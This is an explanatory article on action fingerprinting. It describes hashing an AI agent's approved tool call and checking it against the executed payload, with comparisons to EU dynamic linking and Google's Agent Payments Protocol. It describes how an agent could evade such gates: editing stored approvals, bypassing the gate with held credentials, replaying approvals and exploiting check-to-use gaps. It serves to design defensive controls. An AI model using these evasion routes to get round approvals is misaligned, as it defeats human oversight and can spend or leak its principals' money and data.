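# Action fingerprinting for AI agents: checking that the action executed is the action approved

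## What an action fingerprint is and how the gate uses it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses operations and calls tools to carry them out. It can send emails, place orders, edit files and run shell commands. Some of these operations are expensive or hard to undo, so many agent systems ask a person or an automated policy for approval before carrying them out. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey that found some form of runtime approval in 15 of 21 production agent systems.

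Between approval and execution, an agent may revise its plan, other software may rewrite the arguments, or an attacker may tamper with the request. Action fingerprinting detects such changes. The system computes a short code, called a hash, from the *proposed action*, meaning the operation the agent asks to perform with its tool, arguments and target. It stores the decision under that hash. Just before execution, it computes the hash again from the *final payload*, the exact request about to go to the tool or service. If the two hashes differ, the request is not the one that was approved. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a paper on coding agents, starts from the same premise that an approval is a meaningful boundary only when the operation under review is the one that later runs.

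A component called the *gate* makes the comparison. It sits outside the agent's control and executes the request, blocks it or asks for a new decision. None of the cryptography is new, as Kodathala and colleagues say of their own design, but its application to agents is recent. Most of the direct evidence comes from 2026 preprints, several by authors testing their own systems.

### An order for twenty monitors

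Suppose a company's purchasing agent proposes to buy 20 monitors from vendor V-118 at 240 euros each, 4,800 euros in total, for delivery by 18 December. As a tool call, the proposed action might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "create_order",
  "arguments": {
    "vendor_id": "V-118",
    "item": "monitor",
    "quantity": 20,
    "unit_price": 240,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "total": 4800,
    "deliver_by": "2026-12-18",
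    "attachments": []
  }
}
```

A manager approves it. Before the order goes out, one of these things happens:

- The price rises to 255 euros, which makes the total 5,100.
- Someone changes the bank account on file for V-118.
- The order runs a day late: the agent places it the day after the approval, with nothing in it changed.
- The agent attaches a customer list.

The manager would surely want to know about the bank account and the customer list. She might not mind the 15 euros a monitor, and whether the delay matters depends on why she said yes. A fingerprint is much more sensitive to some of these four changes than to others, and its sensitivity has little to do with how much each change matters.

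### From proposal to execution

Call the proposed action A and the final payload B. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The gate captures A before anything executes.
2. It *canonicalises* A, which means rewriting it into one standard form, so that equivalent payloads give the same bytes.
3. It hashes those bytes. The result, h(A), is the *action fingerprint*.
4. A policy allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. The gate records the decision together with h(A).
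5. When the request to execute arrives, the gate canonicalises and hashes B by the same rules, which gives h(B).
6. It compares h(B) with h(A) and checks that the approval is still valid.
7. If both checks succeed, it executes. Otherwise it blocks the request or asks again, in which case B becomes a new proposed action and the procedure restarts.

*ORPRG Permit Receipts* (2026) requires much the same skeleton: evaluation before the effect takes place, and an authorisation tied to a canonical request and its digest. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it has no standing as a standard. Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, compresses the first three steps into a formula:

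F(a) = H(canon(C(a)))

Here *a* is the raw event, C selects and normalises the fields that identify the action, canon encodes them as bytes in a fixed way, and H is the hash function. Most of the hard choices are in defining C, because it sets the fingerprint's *granularity*, or how much of the action the fingerprint covers. This can range from two fields to every argument and the surrounding state.

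Canonicalisation is necessary because a hash function works on bytes, and the same action can arrive as different bytes. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of its fields, yet swapping two of them changes the hash. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint from the company that makes the system, shows a trace with three versions of one email. The second lists the fields in another order, and the third adds a space at the end of the body and an empty metadata field. All three are canonicalised to the same bytes and so share one hash. Ignoring field order is uncontroversial, but dropping the space is a judgement that trailing spaces do not matter in an email. The same rule applied to a file name could merge two actions that differ. Designers can use a published standard, RFC 8785, for the JSON part, but they have to write their own rules for things like paths and addresses.

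The computation takes far less time than a manager needs to read a purchase order. Fatmi reports a median of 2.24 milliseconds for canonicalising, evaluating policy and recording the decision, measured on a single developer workstation.

### What the comparison can detect

The gate relies on two properties described in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), the American federal standard that specifies SHA-256. Any change to a message will very probably change its digest (the hash function's output), and finding two different messages with the same digest is computationally infeasible. The gate can therefore treat the two canonical forms as identical when h(A) = h(B), and if the values differ, so do the canonical forms.

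That is all the gate learns. A hash has no notion of a small change: one extra euro alters the value as thoroughly as a new vendor does, and from the two values alone nobody can work out which field moved. To explain a mismatch, or to tolerate one, the gate has to look at the fields themselves. Applied to the monitor order, with every field of the JSON above in the fingerprint, the comparison gives this:

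| Change after approval | Does h(B) equal h(A)? | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises to 255 euros | No | Whether the approval allowed a range of prices |
| Bank account of V-118 changes | Yes, since the account is not in the JSON | Whether the gate also hashes the account |
| Order runs a day late | Yes | Whether the approval had an expiry time |
| Customer list attached | No | Whether the fingerprint covers attachments |

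The result in the last row depends on which fields the gate hashes. A gate that compared only vendor and total would pass the order with the customer list attached, because neither of those fields changed. The gate should therefore cover every *material field*, meaning any field where a change calls for a new decision. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, an opinion piece built around a similar machinery purchase, Tsipursky names the supplier, the destination, the total value and the payment instructions. That list is sensible for purchases, but a gate that checked only those fields would still miss the attached customer list.

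### Plain hashes, keyed hashes and signatures

A plain hash is useful for comparing two things, but it can't show who approved them, because anyone can compute it. A party that can write to the approval record can compute h(B) and replace h(A) with it. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026), another individual internet draft, reports a test of this kind. A completely forged approval record, paired with an execution permit whose signature was 64 zero bytes, passed the step that recomputes the digest, but the separate check of the record's signatures rejected it.

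A *keyed hash*, or message authentication code (MAC), mixes a secret key into the computation, so only someone with the key can produce a valid value. Checking the value requires the same key, so anyone who can check it can also forge it. With a *digital signature*, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result without being able to forge it.

Kodathala and colleagues built a formal model of their own approval gateway and replaced the approver's signature with a keyed hash (a shared-key MAC). They checked the model with Tamarin, a tool that either proves a property of a protocol under stated assumptions or finds an attack on it. Each approval still covered only one action and worked only once, and the agent still could not produce one itself. The only property that failed was non-repudiation, which means an outsider could no longer verify who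 approved what. A keyed hash is therefore enough for a company that runs its own gate and trusts its own records, but a bank or vendor that might later dispute the order has a reason to want a signature.

A plain hash can also reveal what the company bought. Someone who sees h(A) and knows the vendor's catalogue could hash plausible orders until one matches. To guard against this, Toraman adds a nonce (a random number used once) with at least 128 bits of randomness to the value that outsiders will see.

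### The gap between checking and using

Security engineers call the underlying fault *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU). Under CWE-367 in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, a program has this fault if it checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between in a way that invalidates the check.

One example in that entry applies directly to the monitors. A program checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between those two steps, an attacker makes the name point to a different file, so the program opens a file it didn't check. "V-118" is also a name, and the bank account it refers to can change. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody altered the vendor's identifier, but the payment system looks up the account afterwards. To catch a changed account, the gate has to look up the account number itself and include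 it in the fingerprint, both when it computes h(A) and again when it computes h(B).

Fatmi also includes a hash of the system state and the policy version in the permission that the gate issues. If the state or the policy version has changed by the time of execution, the component that runs the tool refuses to run it. This would catch the change to the bank account if the vendor record is part of the hashed state. It would also stop the order if an unrelated record in that state changed, because a change to any record changes the hash.

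Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tried to measure how often agents are exposed to such races. They used 66 tasks, each needing at least two tool calls, from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office environments. Checking by hand, they found 56 tasks in which an early call reads something and a later call assumes that it has not changed. These are opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. With their three defences combined, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

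One of those defences merged the checking call and the using call into a single tool, which cut the average gap in the Slack environment from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. MITRE says that shortening a gap makes an attack harder but does not fix the problem. The gap can hardly be shortened for approvals anyway, because it gives a manager time to think, which may take an afternoon. The remaining option is to check again at the last moment. There is little research on the agent version of this fault. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, puts only two papers in the category, *Mind the Gap* and a study of browser agents acting on pages that changed after the agent had planned its step.

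### Executing a stored copy or comparing a resubmitted one

The gate can avoid most of the trouble with B by not requiring the agent to supply it. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, the agent submits a tool call once. The gateway canonicalises the call, stores the result and returns an opaque identifier. After approval, the agent sends back the identifier and the gateway executes its stored copy. If the agent also sends arguments, the gateway hashes them, and if the hash differs from the approved one, it returns `effect_mismatch` and runs nothing.

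With a stored copy, the agent can't change 240 to 255 after the manager has looked. But the gate must hold the credentials for every tool it runs and keep full payloads, which may contain personal data, while approvals are pending. If the agent, or anything it can control, can write to the store, it can also edit the order there, and the gate will execute the edited version unless it checks the copy's hash again before sending.

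Alternatively, the gate can keep h(A) and have the full payload sent again at execution time. This suits systems in which a separate service executes the action. Kodathala and colleagues offer it as a second mode: the gateway issues a short-lived signed token containing the hash, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a token number, and the service that receives the request checks the token itself. This check needs no central store of payloads, but both sides must canonicalise the payload in exactly the same way. If one writes 240 and the other 240.0, and the canonical form does not reconcile them, an unchanged order fails the check. Such a failure doesn't let an unapproved action through, but operators will soon switch off a gate that raises many false alarms.

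The gate has to send the exact bytes it compared. If it compares one copy and then reads the payload again from somewhere the agent can write, the agent can still change the payload after the check and before the gate sends it.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

A fingerprint protects nothing if the agent can change the record, answer the approval request itself or bypass the gate. Kodathala and colleagues therefore define the agent's reach: its memory and context, every tool it can call, every channel it reads or writes (including the chat with its owner), the machine it runs on and any credential stored there. An approval counts as independent only if nothing within that reach can produce it. This rules out a "reply yes to continue" prompt in the agent's own chat and a check that runs in the same process as the agent. They assume that an attacker fully controls the agent, which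 is right for a payment but perhaps too strict for a calendar entry.

The simplest failure is for the agent to bypass the gate. If the purchasing agent holds the password to the vendor's ordering system, it can place the order directly, and no comparison takes place. Fatmi prevents this by having the component that runs the tool accept only requests that carry a permission signed by the gate for that action's hash. He reports that no attempt succeeded in 10,000 direct calls to the tool, 10,000 calls through a different client library, and 10,000 calls with an old permission attached to a new action. In all 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop, the system refused or deferred the action, which engineers call *failing closed*.

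These are a vendor's tests of its own product, and one number fits badly with the rest. The preprint defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permission. Coverage in normal operation was 0.9993, so by that definition about 0.07% of attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes this to faults that the test harness injected on purpose, which may well be right, but the zeros still warrant some caution.

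### Expiry, single use, and how much an approval covers

The order that runs a day late is identical to the approved one, so comparing hashes can't detect the delay. The approval therefore needs an *expiry*, a time after which the gate no longer accepts it. Tsipursky suggests that a five-minute permission for one narrow action is easier to audit than one that a user keeps all afternoon. *OASNT* (2026), an individual internet draft, requires an issue time and an expiry time in every approval token, alongside the digest of the action, a digest of what the person read, and a single-use nonce. An approval can also lapse because of an event. In Wang's design, it lapses if the target, policy, actor or session changes.

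*Single use* means that one approval causes at most one execution. Without it, a valid approval for 20 monitors could be used twice, for a total of 40. The gate has to check that the approval is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests may both pass the check. Fatmi sent a million duplicate requests through 64 parallel workers and counted no double executions.

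However, his system looks up duplicates by the hash of the action, which causes a problem the test does not cover. In January the company may want 20 more monitors on the same terms. If the canonical form contains nothing that distinguishes the two orders, the system treats the second as a repeat of the first, and it never goes out. The delivery date in the monitor JSON would probably differ, but many actions have no such field. Toraman observes that a hash of the parameters may repeat across retries, and gives each execution attempt its own nonce. Kodathala and colleagues enforce single use on the approval's identifier, which has the same result.

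It also matters when the gate marks an approval as used. *Action Evidence Boundary* (Schrock, 2026) puts this step before the tool call. The call's outcome is then classed as executed, failed or indeterminate. It is indeterminate if the connection drops after the order is sent, and if the gate tried again, it might buy the monitors twice.

The price can be approved exactly or within limits. An *exact approval* is valid only for a payload with the same fingerprint, so a price of 255 euros stops the order and the manager gets a second request. A *bounded approval* is valid for any payload within signed limits, such as "V-118, 20 monitors, at most 260 euros each", which would allow 255 euros. The gate can't check a limit by comparing hashes, because they don't show which of two numbers is larger. It has to read the price out of B and compare it with the limit. The hash is used instead to show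 that nobody has altered the limits. Kodathala and colleagues use this method and allow only amounts under a cap and free text up to a certain length to vary. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay fixed at their approved values.

### A match shows sameness

When h(A) = h(B) and the approval is valid, the request the gate is about to send is the one somebody approved, as far as the canonical form describes it. The match does not show that the order is a good idea. If the office needs two monitors and the manager approved 20 without reading, the fingerprints still match. Kodathala and colleagues call independence from the agent necessary but not sufficient because a person can approve a harmful action even when the screen displays it truthfully. Whether the screen does display it truthfully is a different problem. The fingerprint also does not establish whether this manager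 was entitled to spend 4,800 euros, which Wang leaves to a separate policy layer.

Equal digests are also no evidence that anyone executed the action or that any effect occurred, as Toraman states in the draft's abstract. An action's *effect* is what it changes in the world, and it can include changes that the arguments don't specify. For example, an order may trigger an automatic payment, an email to a warehouse and a new entry in a vendor's marketing list, even though the JSON has no field for any of them.

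## European payment law, where an approval is tied to amount and payee

In the European Union, a bank that asks a customer to approve an online payment must tie the approval to the amount and the payee. This requirement, called *dynamic linking*, predates AI agents but does the same job as an action fingerprint. It covers only two fields, so it is easy to see what a gate gains and loses by comparing so little.

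The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015, requires *strong customer authentication*, in which payers prove who they are with at least two independent factors, such as a PIN and a phone. For remote payments, including any that a payer starts over the internet, the authentication must also link the transaction to a specific amount and payee. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets out the details and explains this requirement by the higher risk of fraud in remote payments.

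### What Article 5 requires

The rule is in Article 5 of that regulation, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*. It applies to payment service providers, which for simplicity can be called banks:

- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to when initiating the payment.
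- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and to the identity of that payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

In action fingerprinting, the second requirement corresponds to computing h(A), the third to comparing it with h(B), and the fourth to blocking the action on a mismatch. The first has no counterpart in the hashing, since a gate can fingerprint an action that nobody has read. Article 5 also requires the bank to protect the integrity of the information on the payer's screen throughout the process, so a falsified display breaches the rule even if the code is sound.

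The regulation's fourth recital, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), lists one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible methods for generating the authentication code and leaves the choice open, so a hash is not required. A bank could compute a keyed hash over the amount, the account number and a fresh random value, then shorten it to six digits. It could also generate six random digits and store them next to the amount and payee. In the second design, the code contains no information about the payment, and only the bank's records link the two.

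The European Banking Authority (EBA) accepts both kinds of design in its published answers to questions about the rules. Some hardware tokens have only number keys, but an international bank account number (IBAN) contains letters, so somebody asked whether the code could cover just the digits. The EBA answered that a meaningful part of the IBAN is enough, "or none at all", provided that the requirements of Article 5(1) are met. Dropping the letters is a form of canonicalisation that makes accounts differing only in their letters look identical, so to meet those requirements the bank has to tell them apart in some other way. Another EBA answer says that the payer's device need not compute the code, and that the bank may link it to the payment at any stage before the payer's final authorisation.

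### When the final amount differs

The phrase "any change to the amount" is awkward for online groceries, because the shop may weigh fruit or replace an item hours after the customer authenticated. The European Banking Federation, an industry association, asked whether the final amount could be higher or lower than the authenticated one. The federation read the fourth requirement as covering changes during authentication, not afterwards.

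The EBA did not accept that reading. Its answer depends on whether the exact amount was known when the payer agreed:

| Payment | Final amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote payment, exact amount known in advance | Must be the same as the amount the payer saw and agreed to | Any other amount invalidates the code |
| Card payment, exact amount not known in advance | Equal to or lower than the agreed amount | The bank can execute it without a new authentication |
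| Card payment, exact amount not known in advance | Higher than the agreed amount | The bank must authenticate the payer for the final amount or decline |

The treatment of card payments builds on a rule for blocked funds in Article 5(3). At an unattended petrol station, for example, the final bill is unknown when the customer inserts a card, so the bank may block a sum the customer has agreed to. The code must then be specific to that sum, which the regulation's fifth recital describes as the maximum the payer has consented to. The EBA applies the same treatment when the amount is unknown and the bank blocks nothing.

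The regulation allows both exact and bounded approvals. If the amount is known in advance, any change to it invalidates the authentication code, even a price cut that few payers would object to. If the amount is unknown and the payment is by card, the agreed amount is a maximum. To enforce it, the bank has to keep the agreed amount and compare it with the final one. A gate must do the same for the signed spending limits in the Agent Payments Protocol.

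In a 2020 position paper, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argued for a looser rule, under which the final amount could exceed the authenticated amount if the consumer had agreed to this and the increase was within their reasonable expectations. It argued that a second authentication would be redundant because PSD2 already entitles the payer to a refund of an unreasonable increase. But a refund comes after the money has left the account, and a gate cannot compute whether an increase is within the consumer's reasonable expectations.

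The Federation's more practical complaint was that blocking the expected amount plus a margin ties up customers' money. The EBA's answer seems to address this, because the ceiling works without blocked funds. The shop can therefore ask the customer to authenticate a somewhat higher maximum at the start. The customer still has to approve more than she expects to pay, which may put some people off.

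According to The Payments Association's *Let's talk about Strong Customer Authentication*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed a different compromise, letting the amount rise by up to 20% without further authentication. A fixed percentage is at least easy to check. On the monitor order, it would allow a total of 5,760 euros, 960 more than the manager saw.

### Many payments under one approval

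A company may pay its suppliers in a batch, with one approval for the whole file. Article 5(3) requires the code for a batch to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether this meant every account number, given that a file might contain thousands. The EBA said that it did, so the bank must link the code to every payee, and the code becomes invalid if anyone modifies, adds or deletes an IBAN. The EBA cites the same provision for a single shopping basket that results in a batch of payments.

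The requirement to inform the payer is much looser. According to the EBA, payers should be able to check the list of payees if they wish. The code may therefore cover thousands of accounts that nobody has looked at.

The code may also leave out how the money is divided among the payees. Suppose a batch pays 4,800 euros to V-118 and 1,200 to a caterer. If somebody swaps the two amounts, the total of 6,000 and the payees stay the same, so on a literal reading of Article 5(3) the code remains valid. A careful bank would include the individual amounts, but the provision on batches doesn't require them.

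### The monitor order under the two-field rule

Suppose the company pays V-118 by online transfer and the manager authenticates a payment of 4,800 euros. If the price then rises to 255 euros a monitor, the total becomes 5,100 euros and the authentication code becomes invalid. The code also becomes invalid if V-118's bank account changes and the bank identifies payees by IBAN.

The fingerprint over the whole JSON missed that second change because it covered the vendor number and not the account. Choosing the right identifier made more difference here than adding fields. Article 5 does not guarantee that such a change will be caught, because it does not specify how the bank identifies the payee. A code tied only to a name or a phone number could stay valid while the account behind it changed.

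Nearly everything else about the order can change without affecting the code. For the same total, the agent could order keyboards instead, or ten monitors at twice the price each. It could also move the delivery date to March or attach the customer list. A day's delay makes no difference either, because Article 5 sets no time limit. Banks have little use for delivery dates and usually never receive them. Dynamic linking protects the transfer of money, so a company that also wants to protect the order needs another check before sending it.

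### Why two fields, and what they leave open

The amount and payee are about the least a payment fingerprint can cover and still be useful. If the code covered only the amount, an attacker could redirect the full sum to another account, and if it covered only the payee, the payee could charge any amount.

The Smart Payment Association, an industry group, asked about bank transfers that a customer starts by holding a phone to a shop's terminal. It noted that EMV, the relevant card standard, provided for signing only the amount, not the payee. The answer, prepared by the European Commission and published by the EBA, was that such a transfer counts as a proximity payment and does not need dynamic linking. Signing the payee is presumably less important here because the customer is standing in the payee's shop.

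The regulators chose only two fields, so their rule fits every remote payment, whatever it is for. A person can read both values on a phone, and checking them takes little interpretation. For example, deciding whether 5,100 equals 4,800 does not require a policy on trailing spaces. I doubt a rule about "the material terms of the purchase" would have worked as well across thousands of banks.

There is some evidence that strong authentication reduces fraud. At a September 2026 webinar covered in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention*, payments consultant Karl Illing said that strongly authenticated card payments have around half the fraud rate of other card payments. This figure is for strong authentication as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dynamic linking, and the two groups of payments may differ in other ways.

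Illing also said that fraudsters now bypass authentication rather than break it. Scams in which customers are deceived into authorising a transfer themselves now make up around 70% of fraud volume in credit transfers. In such a scam, the bank can show the correct amount and payee and then execute exactly that payment. Credit-transfer fraud in the European Economic Area came to 2.5 billion euros in 2024, and payment service users bore around 85% of the losses. A manager whose agent has read a forged invoice is in much the same position as these customers, because the amount and payee on her screen match the payment but give her little basis for judging whether to approve it. Kodathala and colleagues have measured what is lost when an approver sees only the amount and payee.

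### The new payment services regulation

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a third directive (PSD3) and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation (PSR). *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its first-reading positions on both on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0. Parliament's second reading, the signature and publication in the Official Journal were still to come, so neither text was law. On 19 November, Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) still described the texts as awaiting adoption by Parliament.

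According to the software vendor Finologee, the regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication and generally apply 21 months after that. On that timetable, the present rule would stay in place until at least about autumn 2028.

Legal 500's overview of the package mentions no change to dynamic linking. This is only weak evidence that the rule will survive intact, because the overview is short and much of the detail will depend on new technical standards. According to The Paypers, the EBA's deadline for these standards is 12 months after publication.

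The overview does list a change that widens the check of the payee's name against the account identifier in credit transfers. Under dynamic linking, a code tied to an IBAN shows that the money is going to the account the manager approved, but not that the account belongs to V-118. If a fraudster supplied the account number before she approved the payment, the code would be valid, but the name check might still reveal the mismatch.

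### Secure Payment Confirmation

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has a technical counterpart to Article 5 for browsers. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) specifies how a customer can confirm a payment on a merchant's site and give the bank signed evidence of what the browser displayed:

1. The bank sends the merchant a random challenge and the identifiers of the customer's registered credentials.
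2. The merchant's site passes these to the browser, together with the total, the payee and the payment instrument, such as a particular card.
3. The browser shows the payment details in a dialog that the site's own code cannot bypass.
4. The customer agrees and authenticates, and the device signs the details along with the challenge.
5. The merchant forwards the result to the bank, which verifies the signature and compares the signed fields with the transaction it expects.

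The comparison in the last step is necessary because the merchant supplies the details to both the browser and the bank. In W3C's example, a merchant tells the bank that a purchase costs $100 but has the browser show $1. The customer's genuine signature covers a total of $1, so the bank can detect the difference and refuse the payment.

The signed data includes the payment instrument, which Article 5 does not mention. But its payee field is less specific than an IBAN. The merchant must supply a display name, a web address or both, and the specification has no field for the payee's bank account. If V-118's account changed, the signed data would stay the same.

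Secure Payment Confirmation is not yet a finished standard. W3C (2023) first published it as a Candidate Recommendation in June 2023 and presented it as a way to meet requirements such as those of PSD2. The version of 2 July 2026 is a Candidate Recommendation Draft, which W3C says to cite only as work in progress. To advance, the specification needs two independent implementations that work together.

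In the October 2026 opinion piece *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais treats Article 5 and Secure Payment Confirmation as precedents for agent approvals. He argues that the verifier must check that what the screen displayed, what the person confirmed and what the system will execute all agree. His main example is an agent that wants to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. That action has no amount, and the employee needs to see which file will be sent, who will receive it, what access the recipient will get and for how long.

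## The Agent Payments Protocol, where approvals carry limits on price and merchant

Dynamic linking assumes that the payer sees the final amount and payee when she authenticates. But a purchasing agent may settle on a price hours after the manager has gone home. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol that Google announced in September 2025, covers both situations. The manager can sign a purchase with its final price and merchant, or sign limits and let the agent complete the purchase within them.

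The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2 of the protocol (AP2). Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups will continue the specification. The protocol initially covers payments that the merchant collects, such as card payments, and bank transfers are on its roadmap. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions for it, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

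A purchase involves five roles:

- The *shopping agent* finds products, assembles the order and presents the signed records.
- The *trusted surface* is a screen, such as a wallet app, that shows the user what she is about to sign. No language model may control it.
- The *merchant* supplies the order and its prices.
- The *credential provider*, for example a digital wallet, holds the user's cards and releases a payment credential for a purchase.
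- The *payment processor* charges the card for the merchant.

The merchant, the credential provider and the processor each check part of the purchase. They must run these checks in deterministic code, even if they also use language models.

### The two mandates

A *mandate* is a signed record of what the user authorised. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods, and the Payment Mandate covers the money. Either can be *closed*, applying to one particular purchase, or *open*, setting limits for a purchase that does not exist yet. A closed mandate that the user signs is an exact approval, and an open one is a bounded approval.

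| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Fields when closed | The merchant's signed order and its hash | The hash of the same order, payee, amount, currency and payment instrument |
| Optional fields | Creation and expiry times | Creation and expiry times, execution date, payment initiation provider, risk data |
| Limits when open | Merchants, items and quantities | Amount, payees, instruments, initiation providers, execution dates, recurrence and budget |
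| Who checks it | Merchant | Credential provider, card network if there is one, and processor |

The merchant writes the order as JSON, encodes it and signs it. The hash of that signed text, computed with SHA-256 by default, goes into the Checkout Mandate as `checkout_hash` and into the Payment Mandate as `transaction_id`. Someone who stole the Payment Mandate for the monitors could not use it to pay for a different order, because its `transaction_id` would not match that order's `checkout_hash`.

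Three more hashes connect the other records:

- `sd_hash`, in a closed mandate, identifies the open mandate whose limits it has to satisfy.
- `conditional_transaction_id`, in an open Payment Mandate, identifies the open Checkout Mandate that goes with it.
- `reference`, in the receipt that the merchant or processor returns, identifies the closed mandate that it accepted or rejected.

AP2 avoids most canonicalisation problems because the parties pass along and store the encoded text itself instead of rebuilding it from its fields. The Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers the wider shopping process and can carry these mandates, does require RFC 8785 canonicalisation for all its JSON payloads.

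The order's hash also goes to companies that don't need to know what the manager bought. To stop them from guessing the order from its hash, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to use a signature scheme that adds fresh randomness, such as ECDSA. The hash covers the signature, so this randomness serves as a nonce.

### The monitor order, approved in final form

Suppose the manager is available when the order is ready. AP2 calls this the *human-present* mode.

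1. Vendor V-118 signs an order for 20 monitors at 240 euros each, 4,800 euros in total, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares both closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The manager reads them and authenticates, and the trusted surface signs them with her key.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
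5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to V-118. V-118 hashes the latest version of its order and compares the result with `checkout_hash`.
6. The processor checks that the Payment Mandate refers to the same order, then charges the card.

If the price rises to 255 euros before step 5, V-118 has to issue a new order. The new order's hash differs from the one the manager signed, so the mandate fails the check. A price cut would have the same result.

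The company that provides the agent may sign in step 3 instead of the user, after its trusted surface has obtained her consent. Merchants then have to trust each company that does this, and the company must keep the signing key where the agent can't use it.

### The monitor order, completed later within limits

In the *human-not-present* mode, the manager signs two open mandates before she leaves. The limits in her Payment Mandate might look like this:

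```json
[
  { "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "EUR", "max": 520000 },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [ { "id": "V-118", "name": "Vendor 118" } ] },
  { "type": "payment.execution_date",
    "not_after": "2026-12-11T23:59:59Z" },
  { "type": "payment.reference",
    "conditional_transaction_id": "<hash of open Checkout Mandate>" }
]
```

The maximum is in cents and equals 5,200 euros, or 260 euros per monitor. Her open Checkout Mandate specifies V-118, a quantity of 20 and the monitor's product number. Both mandates also contain the agent's public key, so nobody can use them without the matching private key.

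When the agent has an order from V-118, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them together with the open ones. The companies that receive them verify both signatures and test the purchase against every limit. They must treat any limit they don't recognise as failed, and can then return the error `unresolved_constraint`. The agent can then ask the manager to approve the finished order.

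Twenty monitors at 255 euros each come to 5,100 euros, and the purchase goes through. At 265 euros each, the total is 5,300 euros, which is over the limit, so the credential provider refuses the purchase. AP2 defines no limit on unit price, but the order must contain exactly the listed quantities and nothing else. An order for ten monitors at twice the price would therefore fail, even though it would pass a check of only the amount and payee.

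The limits for checkout cover merchants, items and quantities, but not delivery or returns. PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 and gets a non-refundable fare, which she hadn't specifically approved. Similarly, V-118 could move the delivery to March without breaking the manager's limits.

| Change to the monitor order | Approved in final form | Completed later within limits |
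|---|---|---|
| Price rises to 255 euros | Fails | Passes under the 5,200-euro cap |
| V-118's bank account changes | Passes | Passes |
| Order runs a day late | Passes unless the mandate has expired | Passes unless the mandate has expired or the payment date is too late |
| Delivery moves to March | Fails if the signed order includes the date | Passes |
| Agent sends V-118 a customer list separately | Passes | Passes |

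The protocol does not cover the last row. Its mandates describe a purchase, so they do not limit what else the agent tells the merchant.

### Who compares the goods, and who compares the money

The specification requires only the merchant to compare the goods with the Checkout Mandate. The credential provider and the card network normally receive a hash of the order, not its contents. If V-118 skipped its check and shipped a cheaper model at the same total, neither would notice during payment. The manager could still prove the substitution later, because V-118 had signed the original order.

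The check on the money is more independent. Before the credential provider releases a credential, it compares the amount and payee with the limits that the manager signed, and it does not benefit from a higher price. So the fields that someone other than the seller checks at payment are similar to the two in European law. But AP2 also lets one company take several or all of the roles. If V-118 is also the credential provider and the processor, the seller controls even the check on the amount.

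The single-use limit on mandates has a similar weakness. An open mandate for one purchase of 20 monitors should not authorize a second purchase of 20. The specification relies mainly on the shopping agent's deterministic code to prevent this. That code must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers, networks and processors in AP2 may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. A compromised agent with access to its own signing key could therefore place two orders, each within the cap. A company that uses AP2 should choose a credential provider that always refuses the second order.

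### Rules for the price

AP2 supports exact price matches, which suit a price the manager has already seen, and caps, which suit a price that may change. A cap is easy to check because the cap and the price are both absolute amounts. AP2 has no percentage tolerance.

A company can convert a percentage tolerance into a fixed price cap when the manager signs. For the monitors, a 5% tolerance on 4,800 euros gives a cap of 5,040 euros, so a total of 5,100 would fail. The company could also define a new type of limit, which AP2 permits if the definition includes a schema and an evaluation method. The limit has to state which amount the percentage applies to, and every company that checks the mandate has to support it.

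The cap applies to the final payment amount, including any tax, shipping and fees that the merchant includes in the charge. If the 240-euro price excludes a 20% tax, the unchanged order costs 5,760 euros and exceeds the 5,200-euro cap. The manager should see and approve a total that includes everything, or the gate will stop orders that nobody altered. However, raising the cap to cover shipping can also leave room for a higher price. If she allows 100 euros for shipping and V-118 ships for free, V-118 can charge 5 euros more for each monitor.

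The payment must be in the same currency as the cap, so a charge in dollars fails a cap in euros even if it is worth less. A cap in dollars doesn't limit how many euros the company's card issuer takes, because the exchange rate and the issuer's fees come later. A company that wants a firm limit in euros should accept only charges in euros, or else fix an exchange rate, with its source and time, in the approval.

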